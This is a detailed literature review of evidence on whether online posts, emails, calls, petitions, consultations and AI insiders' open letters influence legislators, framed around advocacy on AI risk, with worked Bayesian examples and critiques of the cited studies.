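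Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress on AI, but his evidence that the two move together is better than his evidence about which moves first. The same-week regression was also significant in reverse (p = 0.002), with public tweeting 2.4% higher when Congress tweeted more. He takes the gap between 22.4% and 2.4% as a sign that influence runs mainly from the public to Congress, but these percentages also depend on how much each series fluctuates. One or two extra tweets are a big jump for Congress, while the public total of 31,000 probably varies much less in proportion, so a gap like this could appear even if neither side led.

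When he replaced the same week's public tweets with those from one, two or three weeks earlier, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. If the public moves first, it does so by days, which weekly counts can't show. The second method uses earlier weeks, but it normally has to attribute any same-week movement to one series or another, so the 9 to 10% may partly reflect the same-week link.

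As in any time-series study, outside events may also drive both series. Schiff doubts that either group would notice AI through much besides the news and the other group. That seems optimistic, because legislators also hear from lobbyists, officials and researchers. But he acknowledges that his models leave out elections and major events, and that nobody can safely read the results as causal.

### Which kinds of AI tweets Congress responded to

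Schiff also sorted the tweets by keyword into three frames, or ways of presenting AI. The innovation frame covers growth and business, the ethics frame covers social and moral concerns, and the competition frame covers rivalry with countries such as China. Most posts about AI risk would count as ethics, because the keywords for that frame include "harm", "fear", "threat", "humanity", "human control" and words beginning with "safe".

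Congress tweeted 20.2% more about innovation in weeks when the public did (p = 0.015). The increases for ethics (13.1%, p = 0.149) and competition (3.7%, p = 0.733) were not statistically significant. Schiff infers that legislators may listen to the public only when it talks about the economic side of AI.

That is a stronger claim than his results support. The p-values imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −5% to +31% for ethics and +4% to +36% for innovation. These overlap so much that legislators may have responded equally to both. The keywords also missed about three in ten of the public's ethics tweets in a sample that Schiff checked by hand, which would make any real link look weaker. The study is therefore not good evidence that Congress listens to people campaigning on AI risk, or that it ignores them.

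Over the three years, the share of Congress's tweets about AI that concerned ethics rose from almost zero to around half, while the public's share rose only from about 5 or 6% to 8%. Legislators evidently became interested in the ethics of AI without much prompting from people using the hashtag. Their interest more likely came from researchers, advocacy groups and journalists, and ethics was prominent in the New York Times throughout the period.

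All of this predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Legislators together tweeted about AI fewer than ten times a week back then, and they now have a bill before them to ban superintelligence. Extra public attention may influence politicians less now because so many people are competing to be heard on AI, or more because politicians think they could lose votes over the issue. Repeating the analysis with daily counts from recent data would help settle this.

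### Whose attention legislators follow

*Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas and colleagues, 2019) used daily counts, which give a clearer view of who moves first. The researchers compared 651,116 tweets by members of Congress in 2013 and 2014 with about 45 million from four groups of users: 10,000 supporters of each party, 10,000 people who followed major news outlets, and 25,000 Americans picked at random. They counted someone as a party's supporter if that person followed at least three of its members of Congress and none from the other party. They used a computer model to group the tweets by topic and kept 46 political issues, which included gun violence, student debt and climate change but not AI.

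Legislators followed the public more than they led it. The researchers estimated what happens when a group devotes 10 percentage points more of its attention to an issue for one day. After such a jump among Republican supporters, each party in Congress gave the issue a total of roughly 2.5 to 3 extra points of attention over the next 15 days. After a jump among members of Congress, Republican supporters added only about 1 point.

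Members of Congress also followed their own side most closely. Democrats in Congress added about 3 points after a jump among Democratic supporters, 2.25 after one among people who followed the news, and 2 after one among the random users. For Republicans in Congress, the figures were about 3, 1.75 and 1.5. The random users had much less influence in practice than these figures suggest, because they paid so little attention to politics that they were unlikely ever to make a jump of that size.

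Schiff presents his result as contradicting that of Barberá and colleagues, because he found that the general public influences Congress and they found little sign of it. The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because people who tweet with the hashtag #AI are unusually interested in the subject. They are more like the news followers in Barberá and colleagues' study than like its random users.

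For a campaign on AI risk, this suggests that who posts may matter as much as how many people post. A thousand posts from people who already follow a party's legislators would probably get more attention from those legislators than a thousand from people who ignore politics. Legislators also responded more strongly on issues their supporters already cared about, so if neither party's supporters talk much about superintelligence, a burst of posts about it may have less effect than a similar burst about guns or health care.

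Barberá and colleagues describe their findings as descriptive, not causal. They accounted for tweets from 36 large news outlets, which removes one obvious alternative explanation, but legislators and their supporters may also have reacted to the same party emails or speeches.

### From attention to action

Neither of these studies measured anything politicians did other than tweet. *All Talk, No Action?* (Poljak and Russell, 2025) went further, examining more than 370,000 Facebook posts by more than 350 American, Belgian and Australian politicians. When an issue drew more engagement on politicians' own pages, they were more likely to promote concrete legislative or parliamentary action on it, such as a bill or a question in parliament. This held whether or not the issue mattered a lot to people compared with other issues, which is encouraging for advocacy on AI risk because few voters treat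 it as a priority.

Promoting an action is closer to changing policy than mentioning an issue is, but it doesn't necessarily lead to a change. A politician can promote a bill that was already under way or one that has no chance of passing. Poljak and Russell also observed engagement as it occurred instead of assigning it at random, so news coverage of an issue could have increased both the engagement and the action.

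Few of politicians' responses to front-page stories get as far as legislation. *Revisiting elite perceptions as mediator of elite responsiveness to public opinion* (Walgrave, Soroka and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2015 survey of 397 politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The researchers showed each politician seven recent front-page stories and asked what they had done about the ones they had noticed. The table gives the share of the 1,747 cases of a politician noticing a story in which the politician reported each kind of action.

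| Action after noticing a story | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Talked informally with colleagues | 57% |
| Gathered more information | 42% |
| Took part in a discussion within the party | 42% |
| Pointed the story out to a colleague | 27% |
| Took a public stance | 25% |
| Asked a parliamentary question or joined a debate | 14% |
| Wrote, co-sponsored or amended a bill | 6% |

These are the politicians' own reports, but they seem fairly honest. The researchers looked up 63 of the parliamentary questions that politicians said they had asked and found 53 in the official records. The most common responses were private, so studies of tweets miss them. A politician who never posts about AI may still have raised it with colleagues. Only 6% of cases led to any work on a bill. Most online posts are also a much weaker prompt than a front-page story in a national newspaper.

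Walgrave and colleagues also asked the politicians how strongly they thought the public wanted action on each story, and asked 6,210 citizens how strongly they wanted it. Politicians did more about a story when they believed the public wanted action. Each extra point of perceived demand on a 0–10 scale was associated with 0.43 more points of activity on a 14-point scale, where completing one kind of action earned 2 points. A politician who rated demand at 9 rather than 4 therefore took about one more kind of action from the table.

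Actual demand also predicted activity when the researchers considered it alone (0.49 points), but it added almost nothing once they accounted for the politicians' beliefs (0.03 points). This suggests that public opinion influences politicians mainly through their beliefs about it. Online advocacy might therefore have an effect without changing any voter's mind, as long as it convinces politicians that voters care. This also explains why suspicions about bots are so damaging.

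The survey can't rule out the opposite explanation, that politicians who had already acted on a story told the researchers the public wanted action because that made their behaviour look responsive. The measure of actual opinion was also rough, with an average of about 80 citizens rating each story, which would make actual opinion look less important than it is.

### How an online signal reaches a politician

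Politicians can learn about online concern most directly from their own pages, but also through aides, journalists or their party. Schiff cites research in which nearly half of US politicians took part in conversations on Twitter, and about a quarter of that engagement was with private citizens. So some politicians do read and answer what people write to them. But Barberá and colleagues cite survey evidence that politicians give messages on social media less weight than other contact from constituents.

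*The phantom effect of social media* (Goren, Beeri and Vashdi, 2022) tested whether politicians ignore posts that don't have many likes, in an experiment with 100 municipal councillors in Israel. Each councillor ranked five policy areas, such as education, welfare and sports, by importance. They then saw an expression of public opinion about the area they had ranked last, presented as a Facebook post with 57 likes, a post with no like count or a newspaper report. Afterwards, they ranked the five areas again.

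Of the politicians who saw the post without a like count, 35.5% moved the issue up their list, compared with 15.6% of those who saw it with 57 likes and 10.8% of those who saw the newspaper report. Goren and colleagues explain this by loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a possible loss more heavily than an equal gain. A politician who can't tell how popular a post is may worry about ignoring an issue that turns out to have wide support.

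But the evidence is weak. Each group had between 31 and 37 people, and the difference between the two Facebook groups is 11 councillors against 5. Goren and colleagues report that difference as significant at the 5% level, but their test statistic corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.07. Most of the councillors who changed their ranking moved the issue up by only one place. The meaning of the missing count was also unclear. When the researchers showed a similar post to 120 Facebook users, 60% said they couldn't know how many likes it had and 40% thought it had none. The experiment gives people some reason to comment even if they fear nobody will like the comment, but it doesn't show that likes are useless. The councillors saw only 57 likes, an ordinary number for a local politician's post in Israel, and might have reacted differently to 5,000.

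In many offices an aide reads the comments first, and the politician gets a summary at most. If politicians' beliefs about public demand matter as much as Walgrave and colleagues suggest, what the aide passes on matters a good deal. An aide can easily report in a sentence that forty comments asked about the same bill, but if each comment raises a different worry about AI, the politician may hear only that people are talking about AI.

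Journalists can bring a message to many politicians at once. Barberá and colleagues found that news outlets' attention to an issue predicted later attention from Congress more strongly than the reverse, and that the outlets' attention followed that of party supporters more than that of legislators. Schiff found that Congress tweeted 13.1% more about AI in weeks when the New York Times covered it more. Politicians surveyed by Walgrave and colleagues had noticed 73% of the front-page stories they were shown, which hardly any individual post could match. A post that gives a reporter a story may therefore reach more politicians than one addressed to them directly.

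Parties and organised groups matter more as an idea turns into a policy. *Mechanisms of political responsiveness* (Willems, Maes and Walgrave, 2024) uses the same 2015 interviews, in which 345 Belgian and Canadian politicians described the most important thing they had done in the past six months. They named one source for the original idea and then up to two that had helped them develop it.

| Source | Gave the original idea | Helped develop it |
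|---|---|---|
| Own ideas | 22% | 10% |
| Interest groups | 21% | 39% |
| Citizens | 13% | 16% |
| News media | 12% | 18% |
| Own party | 12% | 35% |
| Government | 10% | 23% |
| Scientists | 5% | 27% |
| Civil servants | 2% | 13% |

Because the politicians could name two sources in the second column, the share of a source that stayed equally important should have roughly doubled. Interest groups' share nearly doubled, the share of the politicians' own parties almost tripled, and scientists' share grew even more, while citizens and the media lagged behind. Willems and colleagues conclude that citizens and the media matter more when politicians choose an issue than when they work out a policy. This finding is tentative because the drop in their importance is significant only at the 10% level. Interest groups were the most common outside source at both stages.

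The survey does not separate online contact from other kinds, and its "citizens" include the politicians' own friends and relatives, who may account for a large part of the 13%. Even so, the table suggests that supporters' posts and comments can help get AI risk onto a politician's agenda. Once the politician starts drafting something, an organisation with a proposal and people who understand the technology will probably help more than further comments.

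### Where a comment is most likely to be noticed

A politician is probably more likely to notice a comment about AI risk on their own page than under a general hashtag. Poljak and Russell linked engagement on politicians' own pages to the action they promoted, whereas Schiff found only one or two extra congressional tweets for probably thousands of public ones. Neither study compared the two approaches directly, and they used different platforms, countries and outcomes. This conclusion rests partly on common sense, since a politician or aide is much more likely to see a reply to the politician's own post than one of 31,000 tweets in a week.

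Being recognisable as a supporter or constituent should also help. The evidence about supporters is good for American politics in general, because Barberá and colleagues found the same pattern in both parties. But they measured what thousands of supporters were talking about. A legislator reading a single comment can't see which accounts the writer follows, so won't know that the writer voted for them or lives in the district unless the writer says so.

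Some politicians are also easier to reach than others. Willems and colleagues found that opposition politicians relied more on citizens and the media than members of governing parties did, and that Canadian politicians relied on them more than Belgian ones did. Canadian MPs, like British MPs and members of the US House of Representatives, are elected one per district, so they depend more directly on local voters. But opposition politicians are more likely to ask a question about AI than to pass a law on it.

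Legislators who already talk about AI may respond the most. Schiff found the largest effects among the 42 members of Congress who had tweeted about it at least ten times. His figures for this group can't be right as printed, because they imply 5.45 extra tweets a week from those 42 members and only 1.10 from all of Congress. The direction is plausible, since people who follow a subject notice more of what is said about it. But these legislators need the least persuading that AI deserves their attention, so a comment may do more good on the page of a member who has never mentioned it, even if it is less likely to get a reply.

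Timing probably matters as well. A comment is most likely to influence which issue a politician takes up if it arrives before the office has settled its priorities, for example when a new parliament meets. Politicians may also be more responsive near elections. Barberá and colleagues found that legislators were slightly more responsive to the general public in 2014, when they faced midterm elections, than in 2013.

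These studies tracked the combined activity of thousands of people or asked politicians about public opinion as a whole, so none of them measured the effect of a single comment. A person deciding whether to write has to assume that each comment contributes a small share of the total effect. That may underestimate the effect on a local councillor who gets three comments a day and overestimate it for a senator who gets thousands. Field experiments with legislators come much closer to measuring what one comment does.

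## What messages, petitions and public comments do to legislators' decisions

In three American field experiments, researchers randomly chose which state legislators would hear from constituents or learn their constituents' views, then checked how those legislators voted. These experiments are the best evidence that messages from ordinary people can change a political decision. But none concerned AI or the US Congress, and each covered a single subject.

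### Experiments that measured votes

The first experiment took place in New Hampshire, where groups were campaigning for smoke-free workplaces. Supporters emailed randomly selected legislators and asked them to back the bills. The emails raised support on the critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points, according to *Ask the expert* (Bergan, 2023), which looks back on results Bergan published in 2009. *Writing Your Representatives*, an online review of research on messaging campaigns, reports that each legislator received only about three emails. A New Hampshire legislator represents about 3,000 people, so that is about one email per thousand constituents.

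*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) tested whether phone calls from constituents affected Michigan legislators' votes in 2011 on a bill to require every school district to adopt an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm rang constituents, read them a short script and transferred those who agreed to their legislator's office. The researchers randomly assigned each legislator a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks, or no calls. Legislators assigned calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those assigned none. Higher targets made no detectable difference. The effect was slightly weaker in the 65-call group, though that could easily be chance.

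These estimates are rough. If half of Michigan's 148 state legislators had received calls and about 80% of all legislators had voted yes, a simple comparison of the two halves would have a margin of error of about 13 points. Bergan and Cole adjusted for party, voting record and other differences, which should narrow the margin, and *Writing Your Representatives* reports that both experiments found statistically significant effects. The true effects could still be well below 12 and 20 points. Small experiments that find no effect are also less likely to be published, so the published ones may overstate what messages usually achieve.

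The third experiment gave legislators information without asking them for anything. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a 2008 special session. They then sent a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. This supports the idea that politicians act on what they believe voters want, and suggests that some will change their position when they learn that belief was wrong.

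A later reanalysis estimated the New Mexico effect at nearly twice the original figure, on the theory that the survey results had also influenced like-minded legislators who never received them. In *Information Spillovers*, Coppock (2016) withdrew that conclusion after finding an error in his own code. The corrected analysis doesn't show that information spread between legislators, so campaigners can't assume that persuading a few members will also persuade the rest.

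### Whether the results apply to a national AI bill

The Michigan bill was an easy case. Few other groups were campaigning on it, press coverage was modest, and the parties had not taken clear sides, although some Republicans and at least one conservative Christian group opposed it. Bergan (2015) writes that the effects would presumably be smaller on more publicised and polarising issues. A federal ban on superintelligence would threaten the plans of some of the world's richest companies, and members of Congress already hear a lot about AI from the news. They would learn less from a few calls than Michigan legislators did from calls about school bullying policies.

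Members of Congress also get more mail. In a survey, 22% of American adults said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year. Michael Neblo, a political scientist who gave evidence to a House subcommittee in December 2025, thinks the true share is about one in seven, partly because people overstate how active they are (Neblo 2025). An average House district has roughly 600,000 adults, so if one in seven sent one message a year, the office would receive about 1,600 a week. That is close to the 1,000 to 1,500 weekly contacts that *Writing Your Representatives* cites for congressional offices in 2013.

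This helps settle whether an office would notice about 13 messages, the number each senator would get from a petition with 645 signers. Neblo says the volume of messages regularly overwhelms congressional staff, but 80,000 Hours may still be right that offices hear little about most issues. If 1,600 messages covered a hundred subjects, the average subject would get 16. Thirteen letters in one week about one AI bill would then be about average for a House office, though easier to miss in the office of a senator from a large state.

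Matching the experiments would take more than thirteen messages. A House member with 760,000 constituents would need to get about 760 emails to hear from the same share of constituents as in New Hampshire, or nearly 200 calls to match the smallest Michigan group. These figures assume that legislators respond to the share of constituents who contact them, which nobody has tested. The lack of a difference between 22 and 65 calls might suggest that legislators only need to hear from someone, in which case far fewer messages would be enough.

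*Writing Your Representatives* attempts a fuller estimate of how many messages it takes to change one legislative outcome. It assumes a smaller vote change per message than the experiments found, then multiplies this by the number of legislators and by the chance that a one-point shift in votes changes the outcome. The median estimate for the Michigan legislature is 17,000 messages. For Congress, the paper scales this up by population and doubles it to allow for more competition, which gives 2.2 million messages, with a 90% interval from 810,000 to 17 million.

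On this model, a campaign that sent 19,000 messages to Congress would have about a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a vote. That might be worthwhile for an important bill. But the model assumes that every message adds the same amount, while the Michigan experiment found that larger groups had no more effect than the smallest. If the first few messages have most of the effect, a campaign would do better to find ten callers in every district than thousands in a few cities. The author reports holding the conclusion weakly to moderately and does not rate any of the underlying evidence as strong.

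Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues report in *Mobilising support when the stakes are high* that campaign emails can affect how many people lobby their MPs, even in a bitter national dispute. In 2019, Britain's main anti-Brexit organisation sent one of four messages to each of 119,362 supporters whose MPs disagreed with them, encouraging them to write to their MP or take other action. The experiment measured what supporters did but not whether any MP voted differently, which AI campaigners also need to know.

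In one field experiment, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, to email 7,355 state legislators about AI. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information, and a control version did neither. The researchers tracked engagement, such as clicks on links to further material. The story and the expert information drew about the same engagement, and both drew more than the control email.

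That is useful for anyone who thinks they need technical knowledge to write to a legislator about AI. A nurse could describe how her hospital uses an AI system and expect the legislator to pay attention. But the emails came from an organisation, and the experiment measured only clicks on a link. Clicks show attention, the first rung on the ladder of outcomes for politicians, which is far short of voting for a bill.

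### Why offices discount cheap messages

An office learns more from a message that would be unlikely to arrive if voters didn't care. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that voters in the district care about an AI bill. Form emails have a 90% chance of arriving if voters care and a 60% chance if they don't, because an advocacy group can still find a few people willing to click. Personal calls have a 50% chance of arriving if voters care and only a 5% chance if they don't.

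Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the legislator's belief after the form emails arrive:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

For personal calls, the calculation is:

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 71%

The same numbers also show what the legislator should conclude if nothing arrives.

| Type of message (invented numbers) | Belief before | Belief if it arrives | Belief if it doesn't |
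|---|---|---|---|
| Form emails | 20% | 27% | 6% |
| Personal calls | 20% | 71% | 12% |

Form emails barely raise a legislator's belief that voters care about an issue, but their absence lowers it a lot. If an organised group can't get even a few people to click a button, voters probably don't care. Sending a form email may therefore be worth a minute of someone's time even though offices discount it, mostly because it keeps a campaign from looking unsupported.

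The example also shows why extra messages can add so little. If one advocacy group prompts 500 people to send the same email, the second email gives the legislator almost no new information about whether voters care, because the same group prompted both. The calls in Michigan all came from one consulting firm's script, so an office may have learned little from the 65th call that it hadn't learned from the first few.

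Effort matters in the example only because it makes a message less likely to arrive when voters don't care. In a quiet state legislature, even form emails may be rare. If the probability of their arriving when voters don't care were 0.1 instead of 0.6, their arrival would raise the legislator's belief to 69%, almost as high as the personal calls did. This could explain why a few emails apparently had a large effect in New Hampshire, even though *Writing Your Representatives* says most were probably form letters.

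In *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, Cluverius (2017) argues that technology has made 10,000 emails cost about as much to generate as 100, so legislators can no longer infer from a large number of emails that an issue matters to voters. He expected them to rely instead on whether they trust the source. In his survey of state legislators, the volume of messages had no effect on how they responded to higher-salience issues, and higher volume made them less responsive on lower-salience ones.

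The negative effect should worry campaigners, because most voters still don't treat AI risk as a priority. Many identical emails about a subject that nobody in the district otherwise mentions could look like the work of an outside group. However, a survey is weaker evidence than an experiment that counted votes, because legislators may not know or admit what sways them.

### What congressional staff report

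If offices reason as in the example, they should give the most weight to acts that take effort. In a survey published in 2011, the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that works with congressional offices, asked senior staff how much influence different kinds of contact had. *Writing Your Representatives* reports that staff rated in-person visits from constituents as the most influential, followed by individually written messages, lobbyists and then form messages. Most staff said form messages still had some influence.

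The ranking fits the example well, except that staff rated letters, emails and phone calls about equally, with calls slightly last. Whether people write or say something of their own seems to matter more than which channel they use, so someone who hates the telephone can send an email without losing much. But staff have an incentive to say that they listen to voters more than to lobbyists, so their ranking of voters above lobbyists is less trustworthy than the gap between personal and form messages.

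Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, looked more closely at how offices process the messages they receive. They surveyed 101 senior aides from 91 offices in August 2016 and later interviewed 18 of them. Offices generally log every call, email, letter and fax in a database, sort them by issue, and count how many support or oppose a given bill. Interviewees said these counts often go into the recommendation on how the member should vote. Staff also review the week's most common subjects at meetings where the office sets its priorities.

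That is more encouraging for form emails than the example suggests, because a form email adds one to the count just as a personal letter does. But while an aide can count "vote yes on S. 5493" as support for that bill, they may have no way to count a letter that says only that AI is frightening. *Writing Your Representatives* notes that ControlAI's form letter raised concern about extinction without naming any legislation. Such a letter could still help get AI onto the agenda of a weekly meeting, but it is less useful when a vote is near.

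Despite all this counting, staff were bad at judging what voters wanted. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked aides to estimate the share of their constituents who supported each of five policies, and compared the answers with estimates from large opinion surveys. Of the aides surveyed, 91% underestimated support for background checks on gun sales and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Aides' own opinions strongly influenced their guesses. More experienced aides were no more accurate, and aides whose bosses faced close elections generally weren't either.

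One likely reason is that the people who write to Congress are not typical of their district. Another is that staff trust some senders more than others. In an experiment within the survey, aides imagined receiving letters about a bill. They judged letters from a business's employees to be more representative of constituents than letters from ordinary constituents. Effort can't easily explain this result, which fits Cluverius's argument about trust better. This preference puts someone writing alone about AI at a disadvantage against a company that asks its workers to write.

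Only 101 aides, about a tenth of those invited, answered the survey, so it is weak evidence about small differences between offices. But the errors it found were large and concerned issues that Congress had recently considered. Staff probably know even less about what their constituents think of AI. A campaign could correct them, as Butler and Nickerson did in New Mexico, by sending each office good polling from its own district along with the letters.

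Officials also tend to think less of constituents who disagree with them. Bergan describes an experiment by Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes in which state and local officials rated hypothetical constituents who disagreed with them as less knowledgeable. Bergan and two colleagues then asked local officials to judge an email about the minimum wage. When the writer disagreed with them, officials also thought the writer less sincere, less representative of the community and more likely to have sent a form letter.

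Summarising and citing a study reduced part of this effect. Officials were more likely to think that a writer who did this understood the issue, and they didn't rate the writer lower on anything else. Saying "I have read a lot about this" helped less. Someone writing about AI risk could describe one safety test or documented incident and cite the source. However, the experiment measured officials' opinions of the writer, and a legislator can respect a writer and still vote against the writer's request.

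### Forged and automated messages

Forgery makes legislators discount messages more, because fake messages arrive whether or not voters care. The largest known case involved a federal agency, the Federal Communications Commission. In 2017, it received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. *Fake Comments*, a 2021 report by New York's Attorney General, found that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

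Fake comments supported both sides. A campaign funded by broadband companies generated about 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal by using people's names without their consent, and also sent over half a million fake letters to Congress. The companies had paid contractors to recruit real supporters, but many contractors found it easier to make up the consent. A single college student submitted more than 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

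The real comments did not prevent the repeal. Ryan Singel, then at Stanford, examined about 800,000 comments with unique wording and found that 99.7% opposed it. The commission's majority had set out its plans before the comments arrived, so the forgeries probably didn't decide the outcome. But they gave the commission an easy reason to ignore the count, which hurt the side with more genuine supporters.

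In 2017, unique wording was still a reasonable sign that a person had written a comment. *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, 2023) tested whether that remained true. In 2020, Kreps and Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators on issues such as guns, health care and schools. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote the rest. The reply rate was less than two percentage points lower for the AI-written emails.

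The experiment measured replies, so it doesn't show that legislators gave AI-written and human-written emails equal weight when voting. But GPT-3 wrote much worse than current models do, so the small gap in reply rates has probably closed. Anyone can now produce a thousand letters that each mention a different job, family and town.

This could hurt honest writers. Suppose personal letters start with the same probabilities as the personal calls in the earlier example, and automation raises their chance of arriving when voters don't care from 0.05 to 0.3. A legislator who receives them would put the chance that voters care at 29%, down from 71%. The legislator would be right to discount the letters even if they were all sincere. These numbers are also invented, but the direction of the effect isn't in doubt.

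Offices are starting to use AI to handle the mail as well. At the December 2025 hearing, the subcommittee's chairwoman, Stephanie Bice, said that 150 House members' offices had licences for Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and that every office could have them from January. She also described the market for systems for managing constituents' messages as very limited, with nothing she would call cutting edge, according to the hearing record in the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026). By August 2026, lawmakers and staff were using AI to sort constituent mail, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026).

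Nobody appears to have measured how AI sorting changes the influence of a letter. It could help sincere writers if an overstretched office that used to skim its mail now gets a decent summary of all of it. It could also hurt people who use message-drafting tools like the Center for AI Safety's. A program that sorts letters by meaning can group a hundred versions of one argument even when no two share a sentence, and an aide may then treat them as a single form letter. Details that are hard to invent and easy to check, such as a home address in the district or an offer to meet staff at a local event, should remain more influential.

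The automation also makes it hard to know how much mail Congress receives about AI. Offices keep their tallies private. Campaign groups such as ControlAI count the messages sent through their tools, but those counts leave out people who wrote independently and can't show how many messages an aide logged or read.

### Petitions and government consultations

A petition's influence depends partly on what happens when it is delivered. In Britain, the government responds to petitions on Parliament's website that get 10,000 signatures, and a committee of MPs considers those with 100,000 for debate. A campaign that reaches these numbers can be fairly sure of some attention, but the debates don't change the law, and ministers often use the written response to restate existing policy.

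The US Congress has no such thresholds, so an American petition works more like a batch of letters. Resistbot's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* lists 143 signers, about one for every three House districts. The signers ask Congress for safety testing before release, labels on AI-generated content, an oversight body that can prohibit dangerous systems, and legal liability for developers. These requests are clear, but the petition doesn't name a bill, so an office can't count the signatures as support for one.

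Governments also ask for the public's views directly. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared who commented in three consultations on AI and what officials did with the comments.

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | National AI roadmap | AI models whose weights anyone can download |
| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 |
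| Submissions | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| From individuals | 36% of the 447 published | 1 of 73 | 74% |
| What followed | An interim response that linked comments to planned measures | A final roadmap six days after comments closed | A report that didn't show how comments had influenced it |

Hardly anyone took part in these AI consultations. Even in Australia, which also held roundtables and an online town hall, there was about one submission for every 50,000 people. Colombia gave people just over a week and made the draft hard to find, and most of its respondents were academics. The American notice contained 9 main questions and 52 sub-questions, and commenters left most of them unanswered. The White House's 2025 request for views on its AI Action Plan drew a larger response, with more than 10,000 comments.

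Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. Their case is strongest for Colombia, where the ministry told them that its technical team had analysed the comments carefully and used them to refine the document. The final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content, however, and officials had marked no changes.

Their verdict on Australia seems harsh, since by their own account the government did more than acknowledge submissions. It replied to specific ones, including one from an anonymous individual, and set up a temporary expert group to design safeguards after people had called for specialist oversight. The group lasted only until September 2024, and the government might have created it without those calls. Still, the reply to the anonymous individual is the best sign in these cases that a person without an organisation can get an official answer.

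The American case is hard to judge for a different reason. Many of the anonymous commenters strongly supported open AI models, and the final report advised against restricting such models for the time being. Without an explanation of how officials used the comments, we can't tell whether they listened to the commenters or agreed with them from the start. The lack of an explanation also doesn't prove that nobody read the comments. The case is a reminder that a consultation can attract mainly opponents of people worried about AI risk. Open models concern those people because downloadable models are harder to control or withdraw after release.

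When an American agency is making a binding rule, it must consider public comments and respond to the significant points they raise, and a court can strike down the rule if it doesn't. A comment's influence depends on whether it contains an argument or evidence the agency has to answer, so one engineer who explains how a proposed safety test would miss a dangerous capability could have more effect than ten thousand people who paste in the same paragraph. The agency that consulted on open models had no such duty, because it was gathering advice for a report to the White House.

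## Open letters, resignations and public statements by insiders

Current and former employees of AI companies can tell politicians how dangerous the people building AI think it is, which most constituents can't. Since 2023, they have signed several open letters, and a number have resigned publicly. Most of their statements repeated arguments that had been in print for years, so any effect probably came more from who was making the arguments than from the arguments themselves.

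### How a statement can matter without a new argument

Insiders have seen things that outsiders haven't, so a senator who can't judge whether AI might escape human control can still treat a researcher's fear as evidence. The evidence is weaker if the researcher was already afraid before taking the job. Anthropic has long presented itself as the most safety-minded of the large AI companies and probably attracts people who already worry about AI, so a warning from its staff may be weaker evidence than the same warning from someone who joined the industry unconcerned.

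A statement is also more convincing if the speaker gives up something to make it, such as a salary or shares. The sacrifice is evidence that the speaker is sincere, though they can still be wrong.

Statements can also create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that others know it, and so on. Suppose most researchers at five companies privately want to slow down, but each thinks few colleagues agree. A joint letter would show each of them that the others agree and have learned the same thing, even though it would teach them nothing about AI. This matters when nobody wants to act alone. In February 2026, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on its use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signers accused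 the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Lee, 2026).

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people misstate what they want because of social pressure. Each person who does this makes the apparent majority larger, which gives the next person more reason to keep quiet. Kuran used the idea to explain why the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone. Many people had privately opposed the regimes, but few knew how many others did.

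Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott tested a related idea in Saudi Arabia, in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020). Most of the young married men in their study privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. The researchers told a randomly chosen group what the others thought. About 32% of that group signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest. Learning what other people think can change behaviour without any new argument. The effect may be smaller for AI risk, because many people have no settled view to hide.

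### Why one voice can matter greatly or not at all

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described how such a silence might end in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His example was a riot, but the model applies equally well to speaking out.

In a group of 100 people, each person might have a different threshold, from 0 to 99, for how many others must speak out before they do. The person with threshold 0 speaks first, and the person with threshold 1 joins in. That makes two, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

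If the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the first person still speaks, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, so an opinion poll could hardly distinguish the two groups. Yet the original group looks unanimous, while the changed group looks like one crank among 99 people who disagree.

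Small changes elsewhere have different effects.

| Group | How many speak |
|---|---|
| Thresholds 0 to 99 | 100 |
| The same, but the person with threshold 1 has 2 | 1 |
| The same as the first group, but the person with threshold 50 has 51 | 50 |
| The second group, plus one extra person with threshold 0 | 101 |
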